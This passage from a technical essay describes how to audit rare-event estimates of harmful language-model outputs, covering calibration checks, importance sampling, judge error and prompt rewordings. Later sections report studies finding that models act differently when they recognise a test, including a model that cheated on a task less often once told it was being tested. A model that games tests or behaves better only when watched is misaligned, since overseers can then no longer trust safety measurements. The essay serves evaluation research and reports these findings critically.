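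A prior this broad will generate many datasets unlike the real one. The tester can look separately at the replicates whose simulated ASR@100 is close to the observed one, since that selection depends only on the data. Modrák and colleagues cite Prangle and colleagues (2014), who inspected ranks within subsets of the simulated datasets in this way.

### Maximum-likelihood fits need a coverage simulation

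SABER itself fits α and β by maximum likelihood, which gives a single best estimate and no posterior draws to rank the true value against. The equivalent check is a coverage simulation, in which the tester fixes α and β, simulates many datasets, computes a confidence interval for ASR@1,000 from each, and counts how many intervals contain the true value.

Feng and colleagues simulated how the estimates of α and β scatter when the true values are 0.4 and 4. Ten attempts per request gave much better estimates than five, and 50 were almost as good as 1,000. They also derived an approximate formula for the estimates' variance. A coverage simulation would show whether intervals based on that formula are wide enough.

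SBC averages over the prior, but a confidence interval should have the right coverage at every α and β. If the 90% intervals covered the truth 99% of the time at half of the settings and 81% at the other half, the average would still be 90%. The tester should therefore report coverage separately for each combination of α and β.

Two published simulations come close to this kind of check. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, the source of the earlier coverage figures for textbook intervals, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated 80,000 datasets per experiment. They drew the true success rates from the prior that their Bayesian intervals assumed. Correctly computed Bayesian intervals must then have the right coverage on average, for the same reason that SBC ranks are uniform. Good coverage in this simulation confirms that the code works, but it doesn't show that the intervals would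 have good coverage if the success rates followed another distribution. Bowyer and colleagues also varied the distribution that generated the true rates, which is a harder test.

*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) estimates a model's quality from feedback that only some users give. Its 95% intervals contained the true value in all 50 simulations, while a simpler model's intervals never did. This clearly shows that the simpler model fails, but it is weaker evidence that the paper's intervals are well calibrated, because the true value was 0.62 in every simulation and intervals that are too wide would also contain it every time.

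### Both checks pass when success rates don't follow a Beta distribution

SBC and coverage simulations of this kind draw success rates from the distribution the fit assumes, so if real success rates don't follow a Beta distribution, as in *Depth, Not Breadth*, both checks still pass.

Suppose a fifth of requests never succeed and the rest have success rates drawn from Beta(1, 9). ASR@100 is then 73% and ASR@1,000 is 79%. Fitting a single Beta distribution by matching the mean and variance gives an α of about 0.64. With that α, SABER's anchored formula forecasts an ASR@1,000 of 94%. Running more SBC replicates would not reveal this 15-point error, because none of the simulated datasets contains requests that can never succeed.

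A posterior predictive check is more likely than SBC to detect a misspecified model. In this example, the fitted distribution predicts that about 28 of 159 requests will have no success in 100 attempts, but about 42 actually have none, a difference of nearly three standard deviations. An evaluator can also simulate counts from another distribution, such as a log-normal or a Beta with extra zeros, and measure how far off the Beta-based forecasts are. NIST reports that a related class of models estimates uncertainty more efficiently than simpler methods "when well specified", but SBC can't check whether a model meets that condition.

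### Samplers of answers that contain the event

Some methods try to draw only harmful answers, in the proportions in which the model would give them. That distribution is importance sampling's ideal proposal. In Bayesian terms it is a posterior, with the model's own distribution over answers as the prior and the single fact that the event occurred as the data. An SBC test of such a sampler would go as follows:

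1. Sample answers from the model until the judge marks one as harmful. Call it y\*.
2. Run the sampler under test to get L harmful answers.
3. Rank y\* among them by a test quantity.
4. Repeat with a new y\*.

Discarding the harmless answers in step 1 doesn't bias the test, because SBC ranks are uniform for each possible dataset separately, and here the dataset is "the event occurred".

The likelihood, usually the best test quantity, is useless here because it equals 1 for every harmful answer. A better choice is the answer's log-probability under the model, which Dorman and colleagues use as one of their two scores for whole texts. If a sampler concentrates on a few highly probable answers, the true answers will tend to have lower log-probabilities than the sampler's draws and so get low ranks. The tester can also use the answer's length, the log-probability of its first token and the judge's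 underlying score, if it has one, as test quantities.

In the earlier two-route example, 90% of the model's harmful answers take route B. If a sampler produces only route A, y\* ranks above all 99 of the sampler's answers whenever it takes route B, because route B's answer is more probable under the model. A correct sampler would produce that rank only 1% of the time. It would produce three top ranks in a row with a probability of one in a million, so seeing three would be enough to conclude that the sampler is wrong.

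### The cost of testing rare events

Getting those three harmful answers would take about 300,000 plain samples, since the example's query risk is 1 in 100,000. The true answer has to come from the model itself, so the simulated data contain the event only as often as the model produces it.

| Probability of the event | Plain samples per replicate | Plain samples for 200 replicates |
|---|---|---|
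| 1 in 100 | 100 | 20,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 2 million |
| 1 in a million | 1 million | 200 million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 billion | 200 billion |

Once an evaluator has collected 200 harmful answers by plain sampling, they can already estimate the query risk to within about 7% by counting them. A full SBC test therefore takes at least as much compute as measuring the probability directly. A few replicates are still worthwhile because they can reveal that a sampler misses the main way the event occurs.

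An evaluator could test the sampler on common events instead, but passing that test doesn't show that the sampler works on rare ones. When an event has a probability of 1 in 100, a sampler can find most of the important ways it can happen by trial and error. At one in a billion, the sampler depends on a surrogate score or a trained proposal, which may lead it to only some of them. Pooling events of different rarity in one SBC run doesn't help either, because if the simulated data record which range of harm scores an answer falls in, nearly all the replicates will come from the common ranges.

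A specially built target reduces the sampling needed. In the earlier example, all the harm comes from a less safe model that the target rarely uses, so the tester can sample that model directly and keep the harmful answers. Each true answer then takes only about five samples, even though the event has a probability of 2 in 10 million. A pass would show that the sampler can handle an event this rare when the event has one known source.

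Exact draws can also be rare when the target is a tilted distribution. Dorman and colleagues cap their readability score φ at 15, so at a tilt of λ = −0.5 a tester can get exact draws by sampling the model and keeping each text with probability e^{0.5(φ − 15)}. This keeps about one in 245 of the texts that score 4. At λ = −2, the same method would keep about one in 3.6 billion.

If exact draws are available at a mild tilt, SBC could detect a chain that never changes its first token, like the one in the paper's printed algorithm. The tester would choose a prompt with several plausible first tokens and rank the log-probability of the exact draw's first token among those from the chain's draws. The chain's values would all be the same, so the exact draw's value would often rank at the top or bottom.

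### Plain endpoints

An evaluator who samples an endpoint has no data to make inferences from. Modrák and colleagues point out that when only one dataset is possible, SBC reduces to comparing two distributions directly. For an endpoint, an answer from a trusted copy of the model serves as the true value, and the endpoint's answers to the same prompt serve as the draws. The comparison is then a two-sample test, such as the discrete rank test by Saad and colleagues.

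Ranking one reference answer among 99 endpoint answers is an inefficient use of 100 samples. For example, if the aim is to detect a difference in average length, taking 50 answers from each source makes the variance of the estimated difference about 25 times smaller. Such an uneven split makes sense only when one source is much more expensive than the other. Zhu and colleagues' audit test compares a single endpoint answer per prompt with many reference answers, which keeps the number of paid requests low.

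SBC does show how pooling prompts can hide differences between the endpoint and the trusted copy. Suppose half the prompts are about chemistry. The trusted copy refuses half the time on every prompt, while the endpoint refuses 70% of the time on chemistry prompts and 30% on the others. The rank histograms for the two groups slope in opposite directions, so the slopes cancel when the auditor combines them, leaving only a mild U shape. Reversing the ranks for the chemistry prompts makes both histograms slope the same way, just as a data-dependent test quantity does in ordinary SBC.

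### Weighted samples

SBC ranks the true value among equally weighted draws, but importance sampling produces answers with unequal weights. The simplest remedy is resampling, in which the tester draws L answers from the weighted sample, with replacement and with probability proportional to their weights, and ranks y\* among them.

Resampling is only approximately correct, because a finite weighted sample doesn't reproduce the target distribution exactly. It also duplicates answers with large weights. Suppose a weighted sample contains only ten different harmful answers, all with the same weight, and the tester resamples 99 times. The true answer will be above all ten in about one of every 11 replicates and below all ten equally often, so the top and bottom ranks will each occur about 9% of the time instead of 1%. The histogram will then have spikes at both ends even if the code is correct.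 Correlated MCMC draws cause the same spikes.

To find the cause of the spikes, the tester can draw ten times as many answers from the proposal while keeping L the same. Ordinary resampling error will shrink, but the effect of a wrong weight formula will remain. The spikes can also persist if the proposal rarely samples one of the routes. In the two-route example, 500 proposal draws almost never include route B, so resampling gives 99 copies of route A and y\* ranks at the top about 90% of the time. Even 5,000 draws would miss route B in 95% of runs.

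An exact test is also possible if the tester adds y\* to the n proposal draws and gives it a weight by the same formula. If the weights are right, the chance that any particular one of these n + 1 answers is the true one is proportional to its weight. The tester sorts the answers by the test quantity, breaking ties at random, and computes

u = (total weight of the answers below y\* + U × weight of y\*) / total weight

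where U is a random number between 0 and 1. With correct weights, u is uniform for any n, so resampling error can't cause a false alarm.

This weighted rank doesn't show whether n is large enough. In the two-route example, it passes even with 500 draws. When y\* takes route B, its weight of 0.9 is far larger than the route A answers' combined weight of about 0.0005, so u is almost equal to U and nearly uniform. The weights are correct, but nearly every estimate is ten times too low. A tester who has harmful answers from the model should therefore run both versions, using the weighted rank to check the formula and resampling to check whether the sample is adequate.

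The weighted rank takes little compute if the tester applies it to all answers, including harmless ones, because any plain sample can then serve as y\*. This version can detect numerical differences between serving engines. If the target's log-probabilities are 0.01 too high per token, a 500-token answer gets about 55 times too much weight relative to a 100-token one. The true answers will then be shorter than the weights imply, so the values of u will cluster near zero when the tester ranks by length.

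## What would a full audit of a published estimate include?

Suppose a developer applies the importance-sampling method of Angell and colleagues to one request and reports that "harmful answers have probability about 10⁻⁴, from 500 weighted samples". An auditor can test this claim in six steps, starting with the one that takes the least work. All six would miss some large errors, because those errors come from the judge or the prompts.

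### Writing down the estimand

The auditor first rewrites the claim as a full probability statement, giving the chance that this version of the model, with this exact prompt and system prompt, sampled at temperature 1 without truncation and up to a stated length, produces an answer that this judge marks as harmful. Angell and colleagues' judge, a fine-tuned 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, gives each answer one of five scores from 0 to 1, and they count 0.75 and above as harmful. A threshold of 0.5 would define a broader event. If the model reasons before it answers, the auditor also has to specify whether the judge reads the reasoning.

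It is easy to confuse one estimand with another. A footnote in the same paper describes a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million risk of a harmful output. It treats the chance of at least one harmful output as equal to the expected number, but the expected number is 1 and the chance is 63%.

This step takes an hour or two. If the report omits a setting, several numbers could satisfy the claim, so the later steps have no definite claim to test. Even a complete statement may describe the wrong quantity for the decision at hand.

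### Matching the model and its probabilities

Next, the auditor loads the named weights, applies the stated settings and draws 500 new answers from the proposal. If half the original draws were harmful, the harmful share of the new ones should usually be between about 44% and 56%. A two-sample test on ordinary answers checks the target model in the same way. Both checks take minutes of computing. If either finds a mismatch, the published estimate is for some other distribution, perhaps that of a quantised copy. The checks can miss changes that affect only rare answers.

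The third step is to score the original 500 answers again on a second engine, under both the target and the proposal. At 300 tokens an answer, that is 300,000 tokens, which also takes minutes, though an engineer might need a day or two to get the altered model running on another engine. The auditor should compare log-weights rather than log-probabilities, because a log-probability drift of 0.01 per token cancels if it affects both distributions equally. If it raises only the target's log-probabilities, it makes the weight of a 300-token answer about 20 times too large.

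A large gap between the two engines' probabilities at a single token suggests truncation or a prompt-formatting error, while a small, steady drift suggests differences in arithmetic. Even if the engines agree, the probabilities may be wrong, since both engines may be using the wrong temperature.

### An event with a known probability

The fourth step requires an event of similar rarity whose probability the auditor already knows, and the existing samples may contain one. Suppose many of the harmful answers start with the same token. One pass through the target model gives the exact probability of that first token, say 0.0002. If the proposal starts 40% of its answers with that token, about 200 of the 500 samples will start with it. The sum of their full weights, divided by 500, should be about 0.0002. With the one-sided drift described above, it would be about 0.004.

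This test takes almost no extra work, and a failure means that the weights are wrong or too variable to trust. Even if the estimate passes, the proposal could still neglect harmful answers that begin differently.

If the estimated rate of harmful answers is 1 in 10,000, the auditor can check it by counting them directly. A million answers sampled normally from the model should contain about 100 harmful ones, which gives a relative error of about 10%. Generating them takes 17 minutes at a thousand answers a second, but the judge also has to classify them all. If the count is clearly higher than the weighted estimate, either the proposal missed some way the model produces harmful answers or the judge is flagging ordinary refusals as harmful. If the two agree, the estimate is sound for this request and this judge, but the proposal may still fail on other requests.

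### Planting faults

An audit that finds no errors is more convincing if the same checks have caught errors planted on purpose. Cook and colleagues tested their method this way, as did Gandy and Scott. In an audit, a colleague could plant errors in some runs of the pipeline, leave others alone, and not tell the auditor which are which.

| Planted fault | Effect | What should catch it |
|---|---|---|
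| Scoring the target at temperature 0.9 instead of 1 | A first token with probability 0.0002 gets about 0.00008 | The first-token test, if separate code supplies the exact probability |
| Using 50 draws ten times each | The reported standard error is about a third of the true one | Counting distinct answers, or new seeds |
| Replacing the target with a 4-bit copy | Unpredictable | The two-sample test or the second engine |
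| Stopping the proposal from producing one kind of harmful answer | The estimate loses that kind's share | A direct count or a second proposal |
| Flagging one refusal in 1,000 as harmful | The flagged rate rises from 0.0001 to 0.0011 | People reading the flagged answers |

If the checks catch a fault in all 20 altered runs, the auditor can be 95% confident that the checks miss that fault less than 14% of the time. Twenty runs for each of the five faults, plus 20 clean runs to measure false alarms, require 60,000 answers, far fewer than the direct count.

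If the checks miss a planted fault, they have a gap, but that doesn't show the published estimate is wrong. Catching every planted fault is evidence only that the checks detect errors of those kinds and sizes, and real bugs may be subtler than the ones people think to plant.

### Another seed and another proposal

Repeating the estimate with ten new seeds takes 5,000 answers and shows whether the results vary as much as the reported standard error implies. If they vary more, the published interval is too narrow. But all ten runs can miss the same part of the distribution. In the earlier two-route example, there is a 95% chance that none of them would include the main route.

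Building a second proposal is the better test, but it takes the most work, possibly several days of an engineer's time. The second proposal should come from a different method, and Angell and colleagues list three alternatives to their way of altering the model. If the two estimates differ by much more than their standard errors, at least one proposal is missing something. If they agree, both proposals could still be missing the same thing.

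### What access an outside auditor needs

An outsider who can only request answers from an endpoint can do little beyond the direct count. Generating 100,000 answers of 300 tokens each would cost $300 at $10 per million tokens, but the company might block the account for sending the same harmful request so many times.

To rescore answers, an auditor needs the model's probabilities for text the auditor supplies. Building a proposal by Angell and colleagues' method requires the model's weights, though they suggest future methods might need only next-token probabilities and permission to start the model's answer with chosen text.

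A developer may refuse to share its model's weights, or to release a proposal model deliberately made less safe than its product. It could still share the 500 answers, with the judge's verdict and the log-probabilities under both models for each. An outsider could then recompute the estimate, run diagnostics on the importance weights and read the answers, but would have to trust the developer's log-probabilities.

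### Judge error

Testing a sampler cannot reveal a judge's mistakes, which matter more as harm gets rarer. Suppose the true rate of harmful answers is 10⁻⁵, and the judge flags 90% of harmful answers and one in 1,000 harmless ones. Among a million ordinary answers, ten are harmful. The judge flags nine of those and about 1,000 harmless answers, so the flagged rate is about 10⁻³, a hundred times the true rate.

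The standard correction is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which dates from 1978 and which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives for language-model judges. Let θ be the true rate, s the share of harmful answers that the judge flags and f the share of harmless ones. The flagged rate m is

m = sθ + f(1 − θ)

and solving for θ gives

θ = (m − f) / (s − f)

In the example, this is (0.001009 − 0.001) / (0.9 − 0.001), or 0.00001, which is correct. But the auditor has to estimate f by having people label answers. Among 10,000 harmless answers, the labellers will find about ten false alarms, give or take three. If they find seven, the corrected rate is 34 times too high, and if they find 13, it is negative. The corrected rate is negative about 42% of the time. Even if m were known exactly, getting θ to within 50% would take about 50 million labelled harmless answers.

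In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), three of four corrected rates for one catalogue fell below zero because the judge's false-alarm rate was estimated from just three labels. *ScopeBench* (2026), which measures whether AI agents stay within the limits of their task, restricts its corrected rates to between 0 and 1. When harm is rare, that rule would often turn a negative rate into a reported rate of zero.

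*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) recommends checking the denominator, s − f, before trusting the correction, because a small denominator makes the correction unstable. Here the denominator is 0.899, close to its maximum of 1, so the correction passes this check. It is still unstable because its numerator subtracts two nearly equal numbers. Fiedler studied accuracy scores, where the event is common and the numerator is less of a problem.

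Fiedler also warns against calibrating a judge on one model and reusing the result for another. On biology exam questions, this gave the wrong sign for the difference between two models, with high confidence. When harm is rare, even a tiny difference in f between models can cause a large relative error. If f is 0.0010 for one model and 0.0012 for the other, reusing the first value adds an error about 20 times the true rate.

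Reading the flagged answers works better than the formula. In the example, people would read 1,009 answers and keep the nine that are harmful. They would still miss the harmful answer that the judge didn't flag, and a judge can miss far more than a tenth of harmful answers. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judges that monitor customer-service transactions, concludes that when a judge misses most defects, a flagged rate near zero is almost no evidence of the true rate. People can look for missed harm by reading the unflagged answers among the proposal's draws, where harmful answers should be much more common than in ordinary output.

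Weighted samples can also hide false alarms. Suppose the true rate is 10⁻⁴, as in the published claim, and half of the 500 draws are refusals with a weight of about 2. If the judge wrongly flags one refusal in 1,000, 78% of runs contain no false alarm and give an estimate near 10⁻⁴. In the other runs, a single false alarm adds 0.004 and makes the estimate about 40 times too high. A direct count with the same judge would give 0.0011. An auditor who didn't read the flagged answers might wrongly attribute the difference to the proposal.

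### One request, many wordings

An estimate for one prompt is a poor guide to the risk of the same request worded differently. In their forecasts, Angell and colleagues used 25 rewordings of each request, written by the language model Grok-3. For one request, Phi-4's estimated risk was 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ with the original wording and 0.19 with the riskiest rewording, about 200,000 times higher. For the same request, the estimate rose from 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ to 0.28 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ to 0.45 for Qwen2.5-7B.

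The highest of 25 noisy estimates tends to be too high, so the researchers drew fresh ordinary samples for 100 requests. Within 100 answers, Phi-4 gave at least one harmful answer to 5% of the original requests and 31% of the riskiest rewordings. For Qwen, the figures were 17% and 64%. The high risks are therefore real, but the factor of 200,000 is less certain because the original's risk is too low to verify by counting harmful answers among 10,000.

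If users were equally likely to choose any of the 26 wordings, the average risk of that request on Phi-4 would be at least 0.19/26, or 0.7%, nearly 8,000 times the estimate for the original prompt. But 26 wordings from a benchmark and one language model are a poor substitute for what people type. The results also leave out some of the most serious topics, because Grok-3 refused to reword four biosecurity-related requests.

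### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently when it treats a request as a possible test. Suppose it gives harmful answers at a rate of 10⁻³ when it treats a request as real and 10⁻⁵ when it treats it as a possible test, and it treats the evaluation prompt as a possible test in 90% of its answers. The measured rate is then about 10⁻⁴, a tenth of the rate for users whose requests it always treats as real. The sampler would still pass every check, because about 10⁻⁴ is the correct rate for the evaluation prompt.

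The most direct evidence on real use comes from OpenAI. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks, in tests and in comparable production situations. All six did worse in the tests, so the tests made them look less safe than they were. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for had a large effect. A wrong description of the purpose moved the results in the opposite direction from a correct one.

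Other experiments found that a model looked better when it was told about the test. In *Value Leakage* (2026), a note saying that the prompt was "designed to test your behavior" greatly reduced measured bias in almost all the models tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a similar line cut the rate at which Claude Fable 5.2 cheated on one task from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's rate barely moved, from 57% to 53%. The author did this work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. Both notes mention that the test concerns behaviour, which hints at its purpose and may explain why they had an effect when OpenAI's bare statement had none.

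Researchers also disagree about how much it affects a model's behaviour when the model mentions, unprompted, that it is being tested. Bharadwaj summarises work by the company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute, which found that such remarks are more common in newer open-weight models and inflate measured safety. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites another 2026 study, which found that such remarks had little effect on behaviour.

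If a model doesn't mention being tested, that isn't evidence that it took the prompt to be real. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of six open-weight models. At the best layer in each model, the classifier distinguished test prompts from ordinary chats moderately well. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers showed no sign that it was aware of being tested, and such signs hardly correlated with the classifier's results. The classifier may have partly picked up the style of benchmark questions. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, argues that safety claims can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness the researchers measured.

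Developers can intervene inside the model. In a system-card passage quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, Anthropic reports that suppressing one internal representation of being tested led to "moderate increases in misaligned behavior". For the later Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic judged that awareness of testing had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the blogger cheema (2026) objects that the company says little about the size or direction of the effect on behaviour. An auditor would need both to adjust an estimate. According to Heidari and colleagues, one outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model mentioned being tested so often.

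An auditor can rerun the 500 samples once with an explicit note about testing and once with a prompt that looks more like ordinary use. A large difference would show that the estimate depends on whether the model treats the prompt as a test. A small difference would be weaker evidence that it doesn't, since the model might treat both prompts as tests.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI starts from real, de-identified conversations, which reduces both prompt mismatch and cues that the model is being tested. But OpenAI acknowledges that outside evaluators generally can't get such data because user conversations are private.

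### What evaluators report now

Fiedler observes that publishing raw judge scores without a correction or confidence interval has become common. Companies also express uncertainty in words. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. That judgement draws on many kinds of evidence, so an error bar on one sampled rate couldn't replace it.

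Government bodies have focused more on intervals, as in NIST's February 2026 report, than on samplers. For instance, the UK AI Security Institute's HiBayES has no built-in simulation-based calibration.

Reports of rare-event estimates could use the format in *ScopeBench*. It gives the rate of software-verifiable violations as a lower bound, then adds those that only the judge flagged, and treats the judge-corrected rate as a sensitivity analysis. For a weighted estimate, the report would also need the number of harmful draws, their effective sample size, the largest weight's share and the result of a known-answer test.

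### Is the audit worth its cost?

A sceptic could object that the full sequence takes an engineer a week or more to check a number that a direct count could replace in 17 minutes. Rewording a prompt can change the risk 200,000-fold and a judge can inflate it a hundredfold, so the sampler may not be the main problem, and the time might be better spent collecting realistic prompts and reading answers.

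For a single request at 1 in 10,000, the sceptic is right. The evaluator should count the flagged answers, have people read them, and skip the second proposal. The argument is weaker for a pipeline that will produce many estimates. Generating a million answers to each of Angell and colleagues' 313 requests would take three and a half days per model at the same speed, and a new model version would require another round. Much of the audit's effort goes into code and set-up that the evaluator can reuse.

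For probabilities below about one in a million, counting is impractical, and sampler error can be as large as the errors that worry the sceptic. The estimate in the two-route example was ten times too low in almost every run, and the error can be larger than that. The evidence about wording also depends on the sampler, because the 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ in the Phi-4 comparison is a weighted estimate. If the proposal missed the main way Phi-4 answers the original prompt harmfully, the true effect of rewording is smaller than 200,000-fold.
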